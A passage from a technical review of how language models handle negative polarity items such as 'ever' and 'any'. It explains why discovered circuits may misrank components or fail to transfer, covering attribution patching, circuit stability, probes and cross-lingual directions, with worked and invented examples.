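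Models also seem to need more exposure to learn NPIs than to learn subject-verb agreement. Güven and colleagues compared six models on BLiMPPI and a similar benchmark for agreement, in the 28 languages both cover. The models averaged 89.7% on NPIs and 94.4% on agreement. The difference almost disappeared in the strongest models but was 11.3 points in OLMo 2 32B. The sentences in the two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the rarity of NPIs may not explain the whole difference.

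Even so, models can learn common combinations from a fairly small corpus. Güven and colleagues tested models for seven languages, each trained on ten passes through the equivalent of about 20 million English words. By the end of training, all seven scored well above chance. Rarity is therefore a better explanation for errors on unusual items and contexts than for errors on "not" and "ever".

Patching could show whether the item or the context is the problem. Suppose a model gives "yet" too low a probability in "Have you sent this to Congress yet?" Researchers could take the licensing signal from a negated sentence and insert it just before "yet". If "yet" became more probable, the problem would be the context, because the model can use a licensing signal to predict "yet" but does not treat the question as a licensing context. If the signal made "ever" more probable in a suitable sentence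 but had no effect on "yet", the problem would be the item.

The same approach could help explain why models accept unlicensed items. A model might accept "yet" in the wrong places because it hasn't learned that the word needs a licensor. In that case, removing a licensing signal from a sentence with "not" would barely lower the probability of "yet".

### Licensors the model fails to recognise

A model can also go wrong at the start of the process, and Turkish shows how this might happen. Turkish marks negation with a suffix in the middle of the verb, and this suffix can look the same as one that turns a verb into a noun. "Duymadı" means "did not hear" and "duymayı" means "hearing", as the object of another verb. The Goldfish models split both words after "duyma", so the first token is the same whether or not the verb is negative.

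The smaller Goldfish model scored 62.7% on Turkish, its lowest score in any language. Another small model, trained on less data, scored 75.5%. This second model splits the words into "duy" plus "madı" or "mayı", which keeps the negative ending distinct. Czech and Persian mark negation with a prefix, which is easier to separate from the rest of the word, and the smaller Goldfish model scored 74.5% on Czech and 89.3% on Persian.

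Güven and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. The larger Goldfish model scored 93.2% on Turkish, so the difficulty largely disappears with more data. The other group of small models also learned Turkish last of the seven languages, despite the clearer split.

Word order makes the Turkish case different from the English one. In "Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı" ("Ahmet didn't do anything"), the polarity item "hiçbir" comes before the negated verb. A model reading from left to right can't use the negation to predict "hiçbir". It has to use "hiçbir" to make a negative ending on the verb more probable. A circuit that predicts "ever" after "no" may therefore be little help in explaining errors in Turkish.

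In English, researchers could test for weak recognition of a licensor by comparing "Few guests have" with "No guests have". If "ever" is less probable after "Few guests have", they could replace the output of the early MLP blocks at "Few" with their output at "No". If that removed most of the difference in probability, those blocks would be marking "few" too weakly as a licensor.

The licensor's signal might fade before it reaches the NPI. Jumelet and Hupkes found that their LSTM's preference for NPIs in licensed sentences became less clear with distance from the licensor, and BLiMPPI shows a similar decline in accuracy for newer models. Patching the residual stream at each word between "few" and "ever" would show where the signal weakens.

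## Why a discovered circuit may not reproduce the model or transfer

A circuit can fail even when the full model handles every sentence correctly. Suppose researchers find a circuit on sentences with "no" and run it on sentences with "if", and the licensor's effect on "ever" disappears. The model may use different heads for the two licensors. The search may also have ranked the heads wrongly, picked one of several equally good circuits, or obscured the signal's route by averaging over positions or contexts.

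Hanna and colleagues' NPI circuits did reproduce their models well, but with "no" as the only licensor they say little about transfer.

### Estimates that misrank components

Gradient methods estimate a component's effect from a slope instead of measuring it. Let δ be the change that patching makes to the component's activation, and g the gradient of the metric. The true effect is:

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

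H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The single-gradient method keeps only g · δ. In the earlier toy metric, m = 3 − 5x², the slope at x = 0 is zero, so this estimate is zero. The second derivative is −10, so the next term is ½ × (−10) × 1² = −5, which is the full change in m when x goes from 0 to 1.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* shows that this curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without correction.

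The paper's remedy is to compute ½ δᵀHδ through the whole network, which takes about three times as long as one backward pass. For large changes, researchers can divide δ into steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Single gradient | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
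|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing with "Mary" | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing with "Mary" | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, completing with "Mary" | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia 410M, δ was so large that a single correction overshot and made things worse. On factual recall, even five corrections left most of the error in place.

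These errors matter most for heads near the circuit's cut-off. One head in GPT-2, L4H11, ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the single-gradient estimate, so a circuit built from the estimate's top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

A reliability score can flag such cases without real patching. The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|, and L4H11 scored 1.32. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components were that wrong, so a flag is a reason to check a component with real patching rather than discard it.

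Hanna and colleagues found their NPI circuits with integrated gradients, which average several slopes, so this problem should affect those circuits less. In most comparisons, integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction when applied to one head at a time. But Hanna and colleagues applied them to all edges at once, and none of the tasks in the table involves NPIs.

### Several circuits for one task

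Even exact scores may not lead to a single circuit. Suppose two edges can each carry the signal from "No". A search that removes edges one at a time can drop the first, because the second still works, but must then keep the second. A small change in the test sentences could make the search keep the first edge instead.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its copying task, the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, they found 75 circuits.

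In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its band was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own sample.

Circuits for different bands also looked specialised. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, these extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The extra edges were therefore useful for copying in general, and the search had included them in one circuit but not another largely by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

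In its tests on Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, with 3.2% of the model's edges compared with 2.5%, and tended to contain the edges of the common-word circuits. A circuit can thus transfer badly because it is too small, even if the model does both tasks in the same way.

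How a circuit is tested can hide such differences. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search did not select. In the copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

In these results, two circuits for the same copying task could have an intersection over union of only about 0.37. The median of 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found between different grammatical tasks looks less extreme compared with 0.37 than with 1, although the two studies used different search methods. Kumon and Yanaka avoided this problem in their component maps by scoring every component instead of searching for a subset. Copying is also a simple task, and replacing a common word with a rare one is a smaller change than replacing "no" with "if".

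#### When differences go with performance

Differences between circuits are more informative when the model's performance differs too. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores every edge by how much disabling it changes the model's performance, and keeps all the scores to avoid choosing a cut-off. Sun then ranks the edges for each part of a task and computes the rank correlation between parts. A model is stable if these correlations are high on average.

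Sun divided addition problems given to Gemma 2 2B into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, then linked types whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, which gave about five groups. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different groups, although order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy on a type and its mirror image sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that the model treats the two orders differently.

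#### Finding the same circuit each time

Researchers can also try to make the search less sensitive to the choice of sentences. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the pairs of clean and corrupted inputs with paraphrases. For each of 100 items per task, they average the model's parameter gradients over five paraphrases. Then, separately for the attention heads and MLP block of each layer, they use singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which these averages mainly vary. A component ranks highly if it contributes strongly to these directions and the gradients in its part of the model agree across items.

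On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, the rankings were about as good as those from gradient methods that need corrupted inputs. On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, but integrated gradients did equally well. The main experiments measure how good the rankings are but don't directly test their consistency, which would require measuring how much they change with a new set of paraphrases.

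Applying the method to licensing would take some care. None of the 12 tasks involves NPIs, though three involve subject-verb agreement. Paraphrasing "No guests have eaten anything" as "The guests haven't eaten anything" changes the licensor from "no" to "not", so averaging the two could remove the difference that researchers want to study. Without an unlicensed sentence for comparison, the gradients for "any" would also reflect everything else that makes a noun phrase likely at that point.

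### Routes that disappear when researchers add up positions

Many automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole sentence, which is the sum of its effects at every word. The customer sentence, "No customer that the managers liked has", shows how this can go wrong. Suppose three edges have these effects on the metric:

| Edge | At "customer" | At "has" | At each of the other five words | Sum |
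|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.9 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Second | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first edge has the largest effect at any single word, but it ranks last because its effects cancel out. The second edge ranks first even though it has only a small effect at every word.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found both problems in GPT-2 small on the "Mary" task. They compared the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining the scores. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of these edges, and scoring edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of by a total, changed 17.5%. Using a different sample of sentences changed only 3.9%.

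Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions, so that the circuit includes an attention head's route from one word to another. On the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years, these circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position.

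Sentences of different lengths need a further step, since the fifth word of one may correspond to the eighth word of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as "subject", and combine scores by span, so that "guests" and "guests from the city" count as the same position. A language model can choose and apply the labels. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels, provided that the labelling model was also given information about which words most influenced the model under study.

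The spans must come in the same order in every sentence, which limits the sentences researchers can combine. A scheme with the labels "licensor" and "subject" can't cover both "No guests have eaten" and "The guests have not eaten", because the licensor comes before the subject in the first sentence and after it in the second. Labels for structural slots would work better for testing scope. A scheme with the labels "first determiner" and "second determiner" fits both "No customer that the managers liked has" and "The customer that no managers liked has", so researchers could compare the routes from the two positions of "no".

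### Directions that fit only their training sentences

Some of the evidence on filler-gap dependencies and on the hops between "no" and "any" comes from distributed alignment search. This method changes the activation b on one input so that its value along a trained direction a matches that of s, the activation on another input. Suppose a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (3, 1). Then a · b = 2.2 and a · s = 2.6, so the new activation is (1, 2) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 2.32).

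Training starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it to minimise:

loss = −Σ log p(word expected after the other input | b, with the value of s along a)

Any direction that produces the expected word lowers this loss, whether or not it represents the grammatical feature. In Pythia 1B, a direction in the residual stream has 2,048 numbers, so training can easily fit accidental patterns in the vocabulary or the template.

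Kumon and Yanaka tested for this on filler-gap sentences. They made one test set from the same vocabulary and templates as the training sentences, and another with entirely different words and a different template. On embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", the trained directions did not carry over to the second set, while ordinary patching gave a similar pattern of scores on both. They report the same trend for their other constructions. Because the second set changed both the words and the template, the result doesn't show which caused the failure.

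The trained directions could also mislead on familiar sentences. For the attention output of a whole layer, they scored lower than patching, especially in the early and middle layers, so a researcher who relied on them would have placed more of the mechanism in later layers. Training a direction for each head separately gave results closer to patching.

For licensing, Arora and colleagues' linear probe picked out largely the same positions as the trained directions, so the evidence for hops doesn't rest on those directions alone. Testing a direction separately on new words and on a new template would show whether it depends on the words or the template it was trained on.

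### Information that doesn't predict performance

Researchers might instead choose components by what a probe can decode from them. A circuit built this way could be unfaithful, because the model may not use the information the probe decodes. For example, a probe might recover the structure of a sentence from a layer that the model does not use to work out scope.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models in which probes find syntax more accurately also do better on grammar tests. For each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then compared each probe's accuracy with the model's accuracy on BLiMP.

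The best-fitting of the three probes explained only about 5% of the variation in overall BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. A probe that identified each word's syntactic head explained none of the variation and did not predict accuracy on NPI licensing either. This is surprising because scope depends on the structure that the probe recovers.

A probe's success on a sentence was a poor guide to whether the model handled that sentence correctly. Agarwal and colleagues used four difficult sets of sentences testing agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and checked whether a probe found the link that mattered in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models, which is close to chance.

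Two of the probes did predict accuracy on anaphor agreement. But a control probe, which recovered only similarities between word meanings, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to those similarities. A single correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model uses what the probe finds.

The negative results have limits too. If most models encode enough structure to do the task, small differences in probe accuracy may not affect performance. The probes also recovered whole sentence trees, but a model could track the scope of "no" without one. To show that a model uses decodable information about scope, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the probability of "ever" changes.

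### A pooled circuit that leaves out a context

A search can also fail because the model really does use different heads in different contexts. Suppose it has four relevant heads, whose effects on the metric simply add up. Researchers pool sentences from two contexts, 90% with "no" and 10% with "if", and rank the heads by average effect:

| Head | Effect with "no" | Effect with "if" | Average, 90% "no" | Average, 50% "no" |
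|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 0 | 3.06 | 1.7 |
| B | 0 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.0 |

In the 90% sample, heads A and C account for 4.06 of the 5.0, or 81%. Adding D raises this to 92%, which passes the 85% threshold, so the search stops before it reaches B. Yet B carries most of the signal for "if". The table below shows how this circuit and three others do on each context separately:

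| Sentences used to find the circuit | Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness on "no" | Faithfulness on "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no", 10% "if" | A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Only "no" | A, C | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Only "if" | B, C | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% of each | A, B, C | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The pooled circuit fails on conditionals, but this isn't visible in its average of 0.92. Each of the two circuits found on a single context works well on that context and fails on the other. Giving the contexts equal weight solves the problem here, but with eight contexts, a head that matters in only a few of them could still fall below the cut-off. Researchers should therefore also report faithfulness for each context.

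Sun's stability measure has the same weakness, because it weights each pair of subtasks by how often the pair occurs. The rank correlation between the "no" and "if" columns is −0.63. Two sentences drawn from the 90% sample come from the same context 82% of the time, so average stability is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × (−0.63) = 0.71. With equal numbers of each context, the average is only 0.18.

Sampling sentences from ordinary text would make the imbalance worse. In the Wikipedia corpus used in the LSTM experiments, sentential negation licensed an NPI about 70 times as often as a simple question. Kumon and Yanaka avoided this imbalance by using the same number of sentences for each context and mapping each context separately.

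### Which failures have recurred

No published study appears to report an NPI circuit that fails repeatedly across models or methods. The closest result is about a direction rather than a circuit. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) tested whether a direction for licensing in English also matters in Mandarin.

English and Mandarin have different rules. The Mandarin word "shenme" usually means "what", but in nonveridical contexts it can mean "something". It can therefore mean "something" after the equivalent of "perhaps", where English "any" is unacceptable. Eleven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters reflected this difference. Words such as "perhaps" boosted the Mandarin items 0.42 to 2.33 times as much as negation did, but had almost no effect on "any".

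For each language, Tang measured the residual stream just before the object and averaged the difference between licensed and unlicensed sentences. The licensed sentences used negation, questions or conditionals. Tang then removed this direction from every layer and compared the effect with removing random ones. The English direction mattered for English negation in all 11 models, and removing it eliminated 21% to 76% of the licensing effect. It mattered for Mandarin negation in only four models.

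Four of the seven failures are weak evidence against transfer. They come from Qwen2.5 models in which even the Mandarin direction had no detectable effect on Mandarin, so the method may not work in those models. In the other seven models, the English direction affected Mandarin negation in four and had no detectable effect in three. The choice of measure also mattered. Tang had planned to score only the object, but "Zhang Wei yesterday bought shenme" is acceptable as a question and becomes unacceptable only when the sentence continues as a statement. After seeing this in the first model, Tang added a score that included the continuation, and the figures for Mandarin negation come from that score.

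Transfer was better within English. In eight of the 11 models, removing the English direction also weakened the licensing of "any" by "only", "the first to" and "regret", none of which Tang had used to compute the direction. This is close to the cross-context test that would show whether "any" depends on one property, and the result is evidence against completely separate rules. But the intervention included the last layers, where transfer proves little, so the result isn't conclusive.

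Circuits for other tasks have also failed repeatedly. In the five models Hanna and colleagues studied, the typical circuit for one grammatical task recovered little of the model's behavior on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the well-known circuit for the "Mary" task failed on some ordinary inputs. The attention heads Al Mofael and colleagues identified for negation had a reversed effect on a second dataset, but this was a very small change in one model.

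### Telling a faulty method from a real difference

Suppose a circuit found on "no" has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on "if". These checks would help to find out why:

1. **Test the circuit on new sentences with "no".** They should use new words and a new template. If the circuit fails here too, it has overfitted, and its failure on "if" says nothing about conditionals.
2. **Find a circuit for "if" with the same method.** If even a large one can't reproduce the model on conditionals, the method or the metric may be unsuitable for them, as with the Mandarin direction in the four Qwen models.
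3. **Repeat both searches on fresh samples.** The overlap between two "no" circuits is the right baseline for the overlap between "no" and "if". Edges that appear in most repetitions are more likely to matter.
4. **Compare circuits of equal size, keeping only the selected edges.** If the "no" circuit works on "if" once it has slightly more edges, the original circuit was too small.
5. **Patch the components near the cut-off for real.** This shows whether the search left out a head for "if" because of a bad estimate.
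6. **Add the edges found only for "no" to those the two circuits share.** Then do the same with the edges found only for "if", and measure the gain in both contexts each time.

The copying result and the invented example differ most clearly on the last check. In Pythia 1.4B, edges that seemed specific to one frequency band helped the other bands almost as much. In the invented model, adding head A to the shared head C raises faithfulness only on "no", by 0.68, while adding B raises it only on "if", by 0.80. If this pattern held up over repeated searches, it would be good evidence that the model uses different heads for the two licensors.

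The two heads might still deliver the same signal. To test this, researchers could insert A's output from a sentence with "no" in place of B's output in an unlicensed sentence with "while" and check whether "ever" becomes about as probable as it is after "if".
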